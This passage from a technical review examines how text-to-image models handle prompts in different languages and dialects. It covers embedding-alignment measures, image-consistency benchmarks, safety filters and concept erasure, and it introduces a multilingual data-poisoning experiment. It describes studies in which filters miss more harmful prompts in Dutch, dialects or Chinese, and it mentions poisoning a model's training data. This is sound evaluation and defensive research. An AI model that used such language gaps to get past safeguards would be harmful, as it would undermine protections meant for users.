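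A rotation $R$ can fit even unrelated vectors fairly well when there are few concepts and many dimensions, for example 193 nouns in 1,024 dimensions. It is sounder to fit $R$ on some of the concepts and measure the error on the others.

#### Classifiers trained on English

The last of the four trains a classifier on English embeddings and tests it on another language. A linear classifier picks the concept with the highest score,

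$$\hat{c}(x)=\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot x+\beta_c)$$

where training sets the weights $w_c$ and constants $\beta_c$. This resembles the U-Net's situation more closely than a best rotation does, since the classifier must apply what it learned from English without adjustment.

In the toy example, a classifier that subtracts the second entry from the first and answers "dog" if the result is positive gets everything right in languages A and B. Its score for "dog" is only 0.1 in B, compared with 1 in English, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal the shrinkage. The classifier also ignores the third entry, because English never uses it, so an offset there doesn't change its answers. If the offset had added 3 to the first entry instead, the classifier would call everything a dog. The U-Net may respond to directions that the classifier ignores, and ignore directions that the classifier uses.

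#### Measures for one concept

These averages can hide a failure in a single concept, which matters for a poisoning experiment with only four pairs of concepts. *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment* (2024) describes a simple local measure. It takes a word's 100 nearest neighbours in each language and computes the share that match after translation. An offset or uniform shrinkage doesn't change the score, but the score can show that the Japanese word for "dog" has the wrong neighbours even when most other Japanese words have the right ones.

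### Summary vectors and token vectors

Researchers often apply these measures to CLIP's summary vectors because each prompt has exactly one. Comparing only these vectors can miss differences in the token vectors that the U-Net uses.

Suppose one prompt has the token vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another has (0.5, 0.5) twice. A plain average summarizes both prompts as (0.5, 0.5), so the cosine similarity of their summaries is 1. Suppose also that an image position has the query (4, 0), the token vectors are both keys and values, and there is no scaling by $\sqrt{d}$. For the first prompt, the scores are 4 and 0, so the position receives (0.98, 0.02). For the second, the scores are equal, so it receives (0.5, 0.5). CLIP computes its summary in a more complicated way, but it also compresses up to 77 vectors into one.

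Comparing token vectors position by position is also unreliable because word order and the number of tokens per word differ between languages. One remedy is to match words before comparing them. *How Transliterations Improve Crosslingual Alignment* (2024) compares whole sentences, but mentions such word alignment as the token-level counterpart to sentence retrieval. Averaging over all 77 positions works poorly because padding fills most of them in a short prompt. For example, "a photo of a dog" and its start and end markers fill only seven.

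Comparing the outputs of the cross-attention layers may be better. Their formula sums over tokens and does not depend on the order or number of tokens. An analyst can run a layer with the same queries on the English and the Japanese prompt, then compare the output vectors at each image position. This comparison includes the effect of the learned weight matrices, which a comparison of raw embeddings leaves out.

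### Why a t-SNE plot is not a measurement

Papers often illustrate misalignment with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane. Kakebayashi and Mori's poster has such a plot. t-SNE does not preserve the distance between separate clusters, so if the Japanese points appear far from the English ones, the gap does not measure the size of the misalignment.

For each pair of vectors, t-SNE first computes how strongly $x_i$ counts $x_j$ as a neighbour:

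$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

It then arranges the points on the plane so that their neighbour weights resemble these. The method chooses each $\sigma_i$ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. If the distances between concepts in language B are a tenth of the English ones, $\sigma_i$ also falls to a tenth and the weights within language B stay the same. The two languages can then form clusters of equal size on the plane, which hides the shrinkage in language B.

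The gap between islands has the same weakness. Once two languages are far apart, the weights between them are close to zero and stay there even if the offset grows tenfold. The layout also depends on the perplexity, the starting positions and which other languages are in the plot. Separate islands suggest that a word's nearest neighbours come from its own language, but strong retrieval can test this quantitatively.

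UMAP, a related method, also adapts its scale to each point. Chung and colleagues use UMAP plots of image embeddings as evidence that their model separates classes as well as CLIP does or forms more compact clusters. Their classification scores are better evidence for this, because UMAP itself partly determines how compact the clusters look.

### CoCo-CroLa: comparing the images

Alignment between embeddings is only an indirect sign of what a model will produce. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), which studies text models, points out that embedding scores often correlate loosely with performance, particularly on generation tasks. The generated images are therefore worth measuring as well.

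Saxon and Wang did this in 2023 with a benchmark called CoCo-CroLa, the source of the correctness scores for Stable Diffusion 2 in the previous section. They call the score cross-consistency. For $n$ images of concept $c$ in language $\ell$ and $n$ in English, it is

$$X_c=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos\big(F(I_{c,\ell,i}),\,F(I_{c,\mathrm{en},j})\big)$$

where $I_{c,\ell,i}$ is the $i$-th image and $F$ is CLIP's image encoder. The benchmark also has a self-consistency score, which is the average similarity among the images of one concept in one language, and a distinctiveness score based on their similarity to images of other concepts in that language.

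Together, these scores can distinguish between two of the failures. If the images for the Japanese word for "dog" resemble one another but not the images for the English word or for other Japanese words, the model has probably confused the concept with another. If the images for all Hebrew nouns resemble one another, the separation between concepts has shrunk.

Saxon and Wang tested nine models. The table shows average cross-consistency, multiplied by 100, for four of them. AltDiffusion is a version of Stable Diffusion with a multilingual text encoder. CogView 2 was trained on Chinese, so its images are compared with those it generates from Chinese prompts.

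| Model | English | Spanish | German | Indonesian | Chinese | Japanese | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 76 | 54 | 51 | 37 | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| AltDiffusion | 64 | 59 | 49 | 43 | 55 | 55 | 38 |
| DALL-E 2 | 61 | 55 | 54 | 42 | 44 | 42 | 36 |
| CogView 2 | 37 | 42 | 39 | 42 | 62 | 40 | 38 |

CogView 2 scores best in Chinese and about equally badly in the other six languages, including English. This is good evidence that the model's training language, rather than anything special about English, determines which prompts work. AltDiffusion scores much higher than Stable Diffusion 2 in Chinese and Japanese but 12 points lower in English.

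The English column measures how much a model's English images resemble one another, not how good they are, so a model that generates more varied dogs scores lower. Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2 have nearly the same Spanish score, but that score is 71% of the English value for Stable Diffusion 2 and 90% for DALL-E 2. Even unrelated images have some similarity, so a score of 29 does not mean that the model has learned 29% of the concepts.

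#### Translation errors in the benchmark

CoCo-CroLa's word lists came from machine translation and a multilingual dictionary graph. For *Lost in Translation?* (Saxon, Luo and colleagues, 2024), proficient speakers checked three of the lists and flagged possible errors in 4.7% of the Spanish words, 8.8% of the Chinese and 12.9% of the Japanese. The Japanese word for "rock" meant rock music, the Chinese word for "table" meant a spreadsheet, and the Spanish word for "flame" was *llama*, which is correct but also names the animal. Other objections concerned only formality, so these percentages are upper limits for serious errors.

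They then generated new images with the corrected words in three versions of Stable Diffusion and in AltDiffusion. For each correction, they computed the change in cross-consistency and used a multilingual text model to measure how much closer the new word was to the English one. In AltDiffusion, larger corrections to the meaning led to larger improvements in the images for all three languages. In Stable Diffusion, this held for Spanish, but version 1.4 showed no significant relationship for Japanese or Chinese.

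There were few flagged words, so Saxon and colleagues also created artificial errors in German, Indonesian and Hebrew. For example, they replaced *mata*, the Indonesian word for "eye", with *guru* (teacher) and then changed it back. Using ten wrong words for each concept gave them 1,930 corrections per language and model. Again, the link between improvement in the text and improvement in the images was stronger in languages that the model handled well.

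A wrong word lowers a model's score most in a language the model handles well, so the errors in the original list probably made AltDiffusion's advantage in Japanese look smaller than it was. The errors cannot explain Stable Diffusion's poor Japanese scores, because correcting the words did not reliably raise them.

The study also exposed a weakness in the cross-consistency score. Given the wrong Japanese word for "bike", AltDiffusion drew motorcycles. Correcting the word produced bicycles but hardly changed the average score, because CLIP's image embeddings for motorcycles and bicycles are so close together. A study of dogs turning into cats should therefore classify the images as well as measure their similarity.

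### The Surface-over-Semantics study

CoCo-CroLa measures whether images match those generated from English prompts, but not what appears instead of the intended content. Holtermann and colleagues tested whether a prompt's language overrides its meaning, a tendency they call Surface-over-Semantics. "Surface" refers to the prompt's language and script.

Each prompt names a culture and a type of person, as in "A photo of a German woman". Three templates, three person terms and 171 cultural identities give 1,539 prompts. Native speakers checked machine translations of these into 13 other languages. Seven models each generated one image per prompt in each language, for a total of about 151,000 images. Three of the models, AltDiffusion, Kandinsky 2.1 and Kandinsky 3, officially support languages other than English. The other four were Stable Diffusion v2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev.

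#### The score

Suppose the prompt asks in Finnish for a German person. The study compares the resulting image with two averages. One is the mean embedding $\overrightarrow{\mathrm{sem}}_c$ of all images of German people, whatever the prompt language. The other is the mean embedding $\overrightarrow{\mathrm{sur}}_\ell$ of all images from Finnish prompts, whatever the culture. Both include images from all seven models. For an image $o$ with embedding $\vec{e}_o$, the score is

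$$\mathrm{SoS}(o)=\cos\big(\overrightarrow{\mathrm{sem}}_c,\vec{e}_o\big)-\cos\big(\overrightarrow{\mathrm{sur}}_\ell,\vec{e}_o\big)$$

A positive value means the image is closer to the typical German person, and a negative value means it is closer to the typical image from a Finnish prompt. The score compares the influences of concept and language from the earlier decomposition, but in the images instead of the text embeddings. It needs no caption, so a text encoder's weakness in Finnish cannot distort it directly.

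#### Comparison with human judgment

To validate the score, three annotators with German, Indian and Chinese backgrounds looked at 450 images. For each image they chose among five cultures: the one in the prompt, one that matched the prompt's language and three random ones. Their agreement was moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

The new score matched the majority choice for 74.0% of the images. CLIPScore, the usual measure of similarity between an image and a caption, did slightly better at 78.2%. Without the English prompts, the new score did better, at 79.1% compared with 76.3%. When the new score indicated that language had prevailed, the annotators agreed in 94.8% of cases, compared with 86.8% for CLIPScore.

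Holtermann and colleagues acknowledge that their score is unreliable for English, where it was right only 51% of the time. Their appendix shows that it was right 53% of the time for French, although CLIPScore was no better there. The score was clearly more accurate than CLIPScore in Japanese, Hindi and Turkish, equally accurate in Chinese and Korean, and less accurate in Finnish and German. The score is more useful for finding images that the prompt's language dominates than for ranking all 14 languages.

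#### Differences between models and languages

AltDiffusion was the only model with a positive average, at 0.05. SDXL had the lowest, at −0.048, followed by Kandinsky 2.1 at −0.043. All models except AltDiffusion had a strong surface tendency in at least two languages, and some had it in as many as six. A tendency counts as strong if the model's median score in that language was in the lowest quarter of all such medians, so about a quarter of the model-language combinations would count as strong in any set of models.

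AltDiffusion followed the prompt's meaning in most languages, but in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which it was not explicitly trained on, the prompt's language influenced the output more than its meaning did. FLUX.1-dev had strongly negative scores in Korean, Finnish, Japanese and Chinese.

Score patterns correlated more strongly between Chinese and Korean (0.7) than between Chinese and Japanese (0.3), even though Japanese uses many Chinese characters, so script did not explain the results.

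Holtermann and colleagues also had a vision-language model describe the images and looked for words that were unusually common for one language. Trees appeared in more than 68% of Stable Diffusion's images from Finnish prompts, even though every prompt asked for a person. Almost a quarter of the descriptions of Kandinsky 2.1's images from Chinese prompts mentioned blood.

A score near zero does not necessarily indicate a balance between language and meaning. Kandinsky 3 averaged −0.007, but for six languages, including Hindi, Japanese and Arabic, more than 30% of the descriptions of its images contained words such as "butterflies" or "dreamlike". Other models did not share this style, so these pictures probably resembled neither average.

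The main pattern held in several checks. It was similar when the researchers used DINO, an image encoder trained without text, and the three templates gave closely correlated scores. When they asked for houses instead of people in seven languages, the scores correlated at 0.88 with the original ones. However, houses and people both look different across cultures, and the study did not test objects such as guitars or aeroplanes. It is also not always a fault for the prompt's language to influence the image. Someone who asks in Japanese for the president's house may want a local setting, while a medieval knight should look the same in any language.

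#### Layer by layer

The last experiment examined where the tendency arises. The researchers took the prompt's representation from every fourth layer of the text encoder, normalised it and gave it to the image generator in place of the encoder's final output. They did this for Stable Diffusion v2.1 and Kandinsky 3, in every language except English, with four random seeds per layer. They also computed separate reference averages for each layer and model, because images from early layers look very different from images from later ones.

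Scores were only slightly negative in the early layers, except for Amharic in Stable Diffusion, and became more negative in later layers. In Kandinsky 3, scores for the European languages moved back towards zero from layer 20 onwards, while those for most Asian languages became more negative. Holtermann and colleagues infer that an encoder with too little exposure to a language relies on surface cues, and that its later layers amplify this reliance.

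The early-layer scores are weak evidence. Neither generator had learned to use early-layer vectors, so the images are often close to noise and have little content that could favour either side. The split in Kandinsky 3 is harder to dismiss, because the same layers of one encoder moved the scores of different language groups in opposite directions. That fits the training-exposure explanation, although the experiment did not vary the training data.

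### When closer embeddings do not give more consistent images

Bellagente, Brack and colleagues (2023) compared embedding similarity and image similarity directly in *MultiFusion*. Their model replaces Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder with a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. They retrained only the U-Net's cross-attention layers to work with the new embeddings, using only English captions and images. AltDiffusion retrained the same kind of layers, but with multilingual data.

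The test used translated prompts from DrawBench, a standard collection. MultiFusion's embeddings of the same prompt in different languages had an average cosine similarity of 97%, clearly higher than AltDiffusion's. Each model then generated ten images per prompt and language, and the images were about equally similar across languages for both models.

A likely reason is that AltDiffusion's image generator was trained on multilingual captions and learned to treat somewhat different embeddings alike. MultiFusion's generator had no such training, so it depended on the encoder to make embeddings match across languages. Bellagente and colleagues conclude that a well-aligned encoder can make a generator multilingual without multilingual image data. Their result supports this, but it also shows that a model with higher cosine similarity does not necessarily produce more consistent images than another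 model.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Cosine values from different encoders are not on the same scale, because one encoder may give even unrelated prompts a similarity of 80% and another 20%. The chart shows this baseline for unrelated prompts only for CLIP. The models also share only some languages, so MultiFusion's average includes German and AltDiffusion's includes Chinese. The image measure, multi-scale structural similarity, compares patterns of light and contrast, so two good pictures of a dog in different poses can score badly.

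### What a sound study would report

A study of misalignment in an image generator should start with translations checked by fluent speakers, in more than one prompt template. For each language, it should report the size of the offset relative to the typical distance between English concepts, the separation ratio, and retrieval after subtracting the means, along with a list of the concepts that get mixed up. These measurements should use the encoder layer that the generator uses, and should include token vectors or cross-attention outputs as well as summaries. Each measurement should be compared with two baselines, English paraphrases and unrelated English prompts.

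The next step is to measure the generator's response, using both the difference $D_\ell(p)$ between noise predictions and the images themselves. For the images, the most useful measure is the share that a classifier labels with the right concept, with a human check in every language. Self-consistency and distinctiveness help to explain the errors. Results for individual concepts matter more than one average per language. The error margins should reflect the choice of concepts as well as the random seeds, since a thousand images of dogs still cover only one concept.

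A poisoning study needs all these figures from the clean model before the attack. Otherwise, if the Turkish word for "dog" produces an image of a cat, the model might have made that error before it was poisoned. The study also needs English controls whose embeddings are displaced by the same amount, to separate the effect of language from the effect of distance alone.

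## What counts as a multilingual security gap

A multilingual security gap is a difference between languages in how easily someone can manipulate a model or how well its safeguards work, beyond a difference in image quality. A model that draws poor pictures from Turkish prompts is less useful to Turkish speakers, but it isn't necessarily easier to attack. Security gaps are hard to separate from quality gaps, because a model that misunderstands a language will also respond differently to harmful requests in it.

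### Corruption, output and safeguards

A corruption gap exists if the same poisoned training data changes a concept more in one language than in another. Kakebayashi and Mori claim to have found one. An output gap exists if, with all external filters off, the same harmful request leads to harmful images more often in one language than in another. Without those filters, only the model's training can limit harmful output, for instance because the developers removed harmful pictures from the data. A safeguard gap exists if a filter or other protection misses more harmful requests, or blocks more harmless ones, in one language than in another.

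A model can have one of these gaps without the others. A prompt filter often has its own text encoder and training data, so it may fail in a language that the image generator handles well. If a filter checks only finished images, the prompt's language can affect it only through those images.

Stereotypes also vary by language, but they are a separate problem. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, asked five multilingual models for portraits of people described by one of 150 occupations or 20 adjectives. They wrote 3,630 prompts in nine languages, generated 100 images for each, and had a classifier sort the faces by perceived gender. Their bias score is the mean absolute deviation from an equal split,

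$$\mathrm{MAD}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\left|P(x)-0.5\right|$$

where $X$ is the set of prompts and $P(x)$ the share of one gender among the images for prompt $x$. The score is 0 if every prompt produces equal numbers of men and women, and 0.5 if every prompt produces only one gender.

With the same random seed, one model drew nearly identical portraits for the English "doctor" and the German *Doktor*, except that the person's apparent gender changed. Part of the difference may come from the German word, which is grammatically masculine and can mean specifically a man. Such differences can do harm, but this one is not a security gap, because nobody manipulated the model and no safeguard failed. The same is true of the trees that Finnish prompts added to portraits in the Surface-over-Semantics study. The change in gender would reveal a security gap if an operator had added a safeguard against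 stereotypes that worked only in English.

### Harmful prompts in Chinese

A model can produce few harmful images because it did not understand the requests. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version, with five multimodal language models that can interpret and generate images. They switched off all external safeguards and generated ten images per prompt. The unsafe score is the share of images that OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier, labelled unsafe. The classifier agreed with human labels on 89.2% of a sample of 400 images.

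One part of the test used 30 long English prompts that asked for sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful or political images. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had an average unsafe score of 0.280 and its Turbo version 0.200, while the multimodal models ranged from 0.300 for TokenFlow to 0.613 for Janus Pro. The researchers then translated the prompts into Chinese with Google Translate and had bilingual experts correct them. Both diffusion models scored zero on the Chinese prompts. Among the multimodal models, Janus scored 0.183, VILA-U 0.243 and Janus Pro apparently 0.197.

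The diffusion models responded to Chinese prompts with images that were either damaged or unrelated to the prompt, according to Leng and colleagues, so the models had not become more cautious. This is plausible because Stable Diffusion 3.5 appears to use English-centric encoders.

The multimodal models clearly understood some of the Chinese prompts, but they produced fewer unsafe images in Chinese than in English. Janus Pro's score fell to about a third of its English value, and even VILA-U scored lower in Chinese than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large did in English. The Chinese scores were well above zero but well below the English ones, so calling them high, as Leng and colleagues do, is imprecise. Weaker comprehension of Chinese might explain the drop, but the test cannot confirm this, and 30 prompts are a small sample.

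#### Damaged images in English

Comprehension also affected the English scores. Leng and colleagues noticed that the diffusion models often produced garbled pixels or a picture of written text when given complicated or slangy prompts. To find out why, they took 50 unsafe prompts from the online forum 4chan and wrote a harmless version of each by replacing the offending words. Each model generated ten images for every prompt in both sets.

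Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images for 80.0% of the unsafe prompts and 75.5% of the harmless ones. The Turbo version's rates were 66.0% and 66.5%, while no multimodal model exceeded 5.5%. Since the damage was about as common without the unsafe words, those words cannot be its main cause.

The Moderation API labelled 99.4% of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe. If 80% of a model's images from these prompts are damaged, its unsafe score can barely exceed 0.20, even if all the other images are labelled unsafe. A comparison between Stable Diffusion and a multimodal model therefore partly measures how well each model processes 4chan slang.

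The choice of classifier matters too. A second classifier, which agreed with the human labels on only 73.5% of the sample, rated Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large less safe than Janus on the long English prompts, with scores of 0.383 and 0.313.

### Controlling for comprehension

A safety comparison between languages has to separate what a model understands from what it is willing to draw. Let $C_\ell$ be the share of images in language $\ell$ for which the model understood the prompt, meaning that the people, objects and setting match the request. Let $H_\ell$ be the share of harmful images among those, and $B_\ell$ the share among the rest. The unsafe score is then

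$$U_\ell=C_\ell H_\ell+(1-C_\ell)B_\ell$$

Suppose a model understands 90% of English prompts and draws something harmful for 30% of those. In another language, it understands only 30% of prompts but draws something harmful for 90% of those. If $B_\ell$ is zero, both languages score 0.27, even though the model draws something harmful three times as often in the second language when it understands the prompt. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 in Chinese, $C_\ell$ is close to zero, so $H_\ell$ can't be inferred from an unsafe score of zero. With an encoder that could process Chinese, the model might draw something harmful for a larger or smaller share of the prompts it understands in Chinese than in English.

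$C_\ell$ is difficult to measure on harmful prompts because a model that has learned to tone down a violent request may appear to have misunderstood it. To avoid this problem, a study could pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one that has the same structure and setting, translate both, and ask fluent speakers whether the images from the harmless prompts show what those prompts describe. The share that do can serve as an estimate of $C_\ell$ for the harmful prompts. The 4chan pairs come close to this design, but they were only in English, and an undamaged image may still show the wrong thing.

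Friedrich and colleagues used a related control when measuring stereotypes. They counted how many attempts each model needed to produce 100 images with a visible face. A high count in a language suggests that the gender shares in the model's images may come from prompts it processed poorly.

Uncorrected scores still help estimate how often people who write in a given language will encounter harmful images. But a model that is safe only because its text encoder handles Chinese poorly will lose that protection once an operator translates prompts into English or installs a better encoder.

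### English and Dutch prompts

Blocking rates have the same weakness as unsafe scores. Pladet's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation* (July 2024), tested the safety filters of Stable Diffusion v1.5 and DALL-E 3 in English and Dutch. Chatbots wrote 500 sexually explicit and 500 violent prompts in English, and ChatGPT translated them into Dutch. The table shows the results for the sexual prompts. Pladet graded the images by hand, and "nudity" covers every grade above zero, starting with partial nudity.

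| Sexually explicit prompts | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion: prompts blocked | 288 (58%) | 57 (11%) |
| Stable Diffusion: images let through | 212 | 443 |
| Stable Diffusion: images let through that show nudity | 50 | 11 |
| DALL-E 3: prompts blocked | 474 (95%) | 470 (94%) |

With Stable Diffusion, the Dutch prompts produced far fewer images with nudity, even though the filter stopped far fewer of them. This suggests that the model often failed to interpret the Dutch correctly, so the difference in filtering may overstate the safeguard gap.

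The meaning of the blocking rates depends on whether the filter checks the prompt or the image. The thesis describes it both ways, but the filter that normally comes with Stable Diffusion v1.5 checks the finished image. If the model rarely generates nudity from Dutch prompts, such a filter has little to block. If every blocked prompt had led to an explicit image, the filter would have caught 288 of 338 such images in English (85%) and 57 of 68 in Dutch (84%). These figures are rough because some blocked images were probably harmless, but they show that a filter could work equally well in both languages and still block five times as many English prompts.

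Pladet tried to check whether the models understood the prompts by measuring the CLIP similarity between each image and its prompt. For the sexual prompts in Stable Diffusion, the median was 0.243 in English and 0.240 in Dutch, not a significant difference. But CLIP was trained mostly on English, so its score is a poor measure of whether an image matches a Dutch sentence. DALL-E 3 translates Dutch prompts into English and rewrites them before generating an image, yet its median similarity for sexual prompts was only 0.188 in Dutch, compared with 0.236 in English. Pladet suggests that the translation may have lost some of the meaning, but CLIP's weakness in Dutch could produce the same result.

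Stable Diffusion blocked none of the violent prompts in either language. DALL-E 3 was stricter in Dutch, blocking about 66% of them, compared with about 45% in English. Of the 500 prompts in each language, 187 in English and 131 in Dutch led to an image with at least implied violence.

Pladet identifies one weakness, in longer versions of the sexual prompts that Stable Diffusion had blocked at first. The filter blocked 75% of these in English and 37% in Dutch, and a slightly larger share of the Dutch images contained nudity. However, the comparison starts from 288 English prompts and 57 Dutch ones, because the filter had blocked different numbers in the first round. Only nine images contained nudity, five English and four Dutch, which is too few to establish a gap.

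### Filters and English dialects

Comparing varieties of one language makes it easier to hold comprehension constant. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, August 2026) tested image safety systems on five varieties of English. The test began with 4,616 prompts in standard American English, of which 2,216 were for harmful images and 2,400 came from captions of ordinary photographs. GPT-5.4 rewrote each one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Chicano English, Colloquial Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English, producing 23,080 dialect prompts.

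The study tested three text filters. NSFW-T is a small open-source classifier that gives each prompt a toxicity score between 0 and 1. LatentGuard compares a prompt's embedding with those of known harmful concepts. The third filter was OpenAI's Moderation API, which received only the prompts. In the table, "caught" is the share of harmful prompts a filter flags, and "false alarms" is the share of harmless prompts it flags. The first row gives percentages, and the other rows give changes in percentage points.

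| Variety | NSFW-T: caught | NSFW-T: false alarms | LatentGuard: caught | LatentGuard: false alarms | OpenAI: caught | OpenAI: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6 | 15.6 | 37.3 | 3.8 | 30.0 | 0.2 |
| AAVE | +16.5 | +16.8 | +15.1 | +4.3 | −3.1 | −0.1 |
| Chicano | +4.5 | +28.2 | +7.9 | −1.0 | −1.9 | 0.0 |
| Singaporean | +2.4 | +5.7 | +4.7 | +4.8 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Indian | −2.2 | +0.1 | −2.7 | −2.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
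| Jamaican | +1.6 | −7.5 | +4.4 | +2.7 | −4.6 | 0.0 |

The filters made different kinds of errors. NSFW-T flagged 43.8% of the harmless prompts in Chicano English, almost three times its rate for standard English. OpenAI's filter caught fewer harmful prompts in four of the dialects, while LatentGuard usually caught more. LatentGuard's higher rate is better detection, because these prompts do ask for harmful images, although Kim and colleagues call it over-flagging. The actual harm to users comes from its extra false alarms in three dialects. A single accuracy figure for all prompts would hide most of these differences.

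#### The matched-typo control

A filter might react to any unfamiliar text, whether or not it is dialect. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until the CLIP embeddings had moved as far from the originals as those of the dialect versions, measured by cosine similarity. They repeated this with five random seeds and subtracted the effect of the typos from the effect of the dialect:

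$$\text{bias gap}=\Delta_{\text{dialect}}-\Delta_{\text{typo}}$$

Typos matched to Chicano English barely changed NSFW-T's false alarm rate (−0.1 points), leaving a bias gap of 28.3 points between the dialect and the typos. LatentGuard's detection rate for harmful prompts rose 15.1 points with AAVE but fell 3.6 points with matching typos, a gap of 18.8 points (the figures are rounded). Distance from standard English therefore cannot explain these shifts.

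In other cases, more of the dialect effect could be a general reaction to unusual text, because typos alone produced over half of it. The share of harmful prompts that OpenAI's filter caught fell by 4.6 points in Jamaican English and by 2.8 points with matching typos. LatentGuard's false alarm rate rose by 4.3 points in AAVE and by 3.1 points with typos.

Typos are an imperfect control because they can destroy the words that make a prompt harmful. One prompt about a monster at a family dinner had a toxicity score of 0.77 in standard English and 0.84 in AAVE, but only 0.13 after typos changed "grotesque" and "fleshy". Losing such words inflates the bias gap for harmful prompts. The typos also match the dialects only in CLIP's embedding space, and NSFW-T uses a different encoder, where the distances may differ.

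A language model wrote the dialect prompts, and no native speakers checked them. The filter scored a harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in AAVE. It may have reacted to the word "sick", which the AAVE version uses to describe his jump. Kim and colleagues translated all the dialect prompts back into standard English with another model and found that toxicity and meaning had barely changed. This rules out large shifts in meaning, but it doesn't show that speakers of these dialects would write such prompts.

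#### Generator and guardrails

Writing the same prompts in dialect had little effect on how toxic the generated images were. Kim and colleagues ran the standard and dialect versions through Stable Diffusion 1.4 without safeguards, using the same random seed for both. Average scores from two image classifiers, multiplied by 100, changed by at most 1.89 points for any dialect. The largest change, for harmless prompts in Jamaican English, isn't negligible because the starting score was only 6.67. The classifiers measured only harmful content, and a dialect prompt may still produce a less accurate picture, as earlier research cited in the study found.

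Next, the researchers added two guardrails to the generator, one at a time. PromptGuard adds a set of trained safety vectors to the prompt's embeddings. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the prompt as it is and steers the denoising process away from harmful concepts. The researchers counted a harmless image as over-censored if the guardrail lowered its CLIP similarity to the standard English prompt by more than 0.1. PromptGuard over-censored about 20% of the images from standard English prompts and 40% to 50% of those from dialect prompts. SLD over-censored less than 1% of the images for standard English and for every dialect.

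SLD treats dialects more equally partly because it rarely intervenes, which keeps the gaps between dialects small. Among prompts that had produced toxic images in both versions without a guardrail, SLD still let through between 54% and 88% of the dialect images, depending on the dialect and classifier, while PromptGuard let through at most about 15%. Both guardrails also suppressed more images for harmful prompts in Jamaican English than for their standard versions, according to at least one classifier. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the CLIP text encoder that both guardrails share, which would mean that the encoder is not entirely free of the problem.

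#### Training data and other languages

To see where the filters' errors come from, Kim and colleagues trained classifiers of the same design as NSFW-T on different mixtures of their prompts. Classifiers trained only on standard English had an average accuracy of 95.0%, but this fell to 68.2% for the worst combination of dialect and prompt type. Their false-alarm rates for the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 points on average. Training on equal shares of all six varieties eliminated this difference, and including even 1% dialect text reduced it to about 0.1 points.

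This is strong evidence that training data can cause a safeguard gap and that a small addition can repair it, at least on similar prompts. The near-perfect scores probably overstate how well the repair would work in practice, because the same language model wrote the dialect prompts for training and testing. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different collections, which makes them easier to tell apart.

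Outside English, OpenAI's filter also caught fewer harmful prompts in dialects than in standard languages. It caught 31.9% in standard German but 24.1% in Bavarian, and 27.7% in standard Arabic but 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. The drop from standard German to Bavarian is larger than the difference between standard English, at 30.0%, and either standard German or standard Arabic. A study that tests only the standard form of each language could miss the people whom a filter protects least.

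The generator's text encoder may contribute to some of the filters' errors. LatentGuard builds on the text encoder of the image model it protects, so it can inherit that encoder's weaknesses. NSFW-T uses a separate language model, DistilBERT, so its false alarms cannot come from the generator's encoder. A better encoder would help someone who writes in Jamaican English get the right picture, but a separate text filter could still block the request. Researchers therefore need to test a service's components separately before attributing a gap to misaligned embeddings.

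### Safeguards defined by English wording

Concept erasure retrains the image generator itself so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. One common method uses the original model's noise predictions as training targets. If $\epsilon_0$ is the original U-Net, $\epsilon_\theta$ the retrained one and $c$ an English phrase for the concept, training pushes the new prediction towards

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\;\approx\;\epsilon_0(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big(\epsilon_0(z_t,c)-\epsilon_0(z_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

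where $\eta$ sets the strength. This is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed, so a prompt for the concept now steers the image away from it.

The formula contains only the English phrase. Whether the change extends to a synonym or a translation depends partly on which weights the training adjusts. If only the cross-attention layers change, the model may stop producing guitars from the vectors for "guitar" but still produce them from other vectors. If the layers that process the image change, the model may become less able to draw guitars from any wording. The two effects can overlap, because a foreign word that produces guitars may have vectors similar to the English ones, as the Indonesian *gitar* might.

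The dialect study gives only indirect evidence on this, because Kim and colleagues mention two erasure methods from 2023 but tested neither. They found that PromptGuard, which acts on the text embeddings, was more sensitive to wording than SLD, which acts during denoising. Erasure in the cross-attention layers and erasure elsewhere in the U-Net might also differ in sensitivity to wording, but SLD's weaker intervention makes the comparison hard to interpret.

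A direct test would generate images of the concept in several languages before and after erasure. If $A_\ell$ is the share of images that show the concept when the prompt names it in language $\ell$, the useful number is the fraction that survives,

$$K_\ell=\frac{A_\ell^{\text{after}}}{A_\ell^{\text{before}}}$$

A language with a much higher $K_\ell$ than English would have a safeguard gap. If the model could not draw a guitar from the Hebrew word before the erasure, the denominator is close to zero and the test cannot show whether the erasure works in Hebrew. There appears to be no published test of this kind on image models, so it remains unknown how far English-defined erasure carries over to other languages.

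## The ten-language data poisoning experiment

To look for a corruption gap, Kakebayashi and Mori poisoned a model once, in English, and checked how far the damage extended across ten languages. Most earlier work on poisoning used only English. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), for example, covers attacks on the training of CLIP itself, but only for English models, and leaves other languages to future research.

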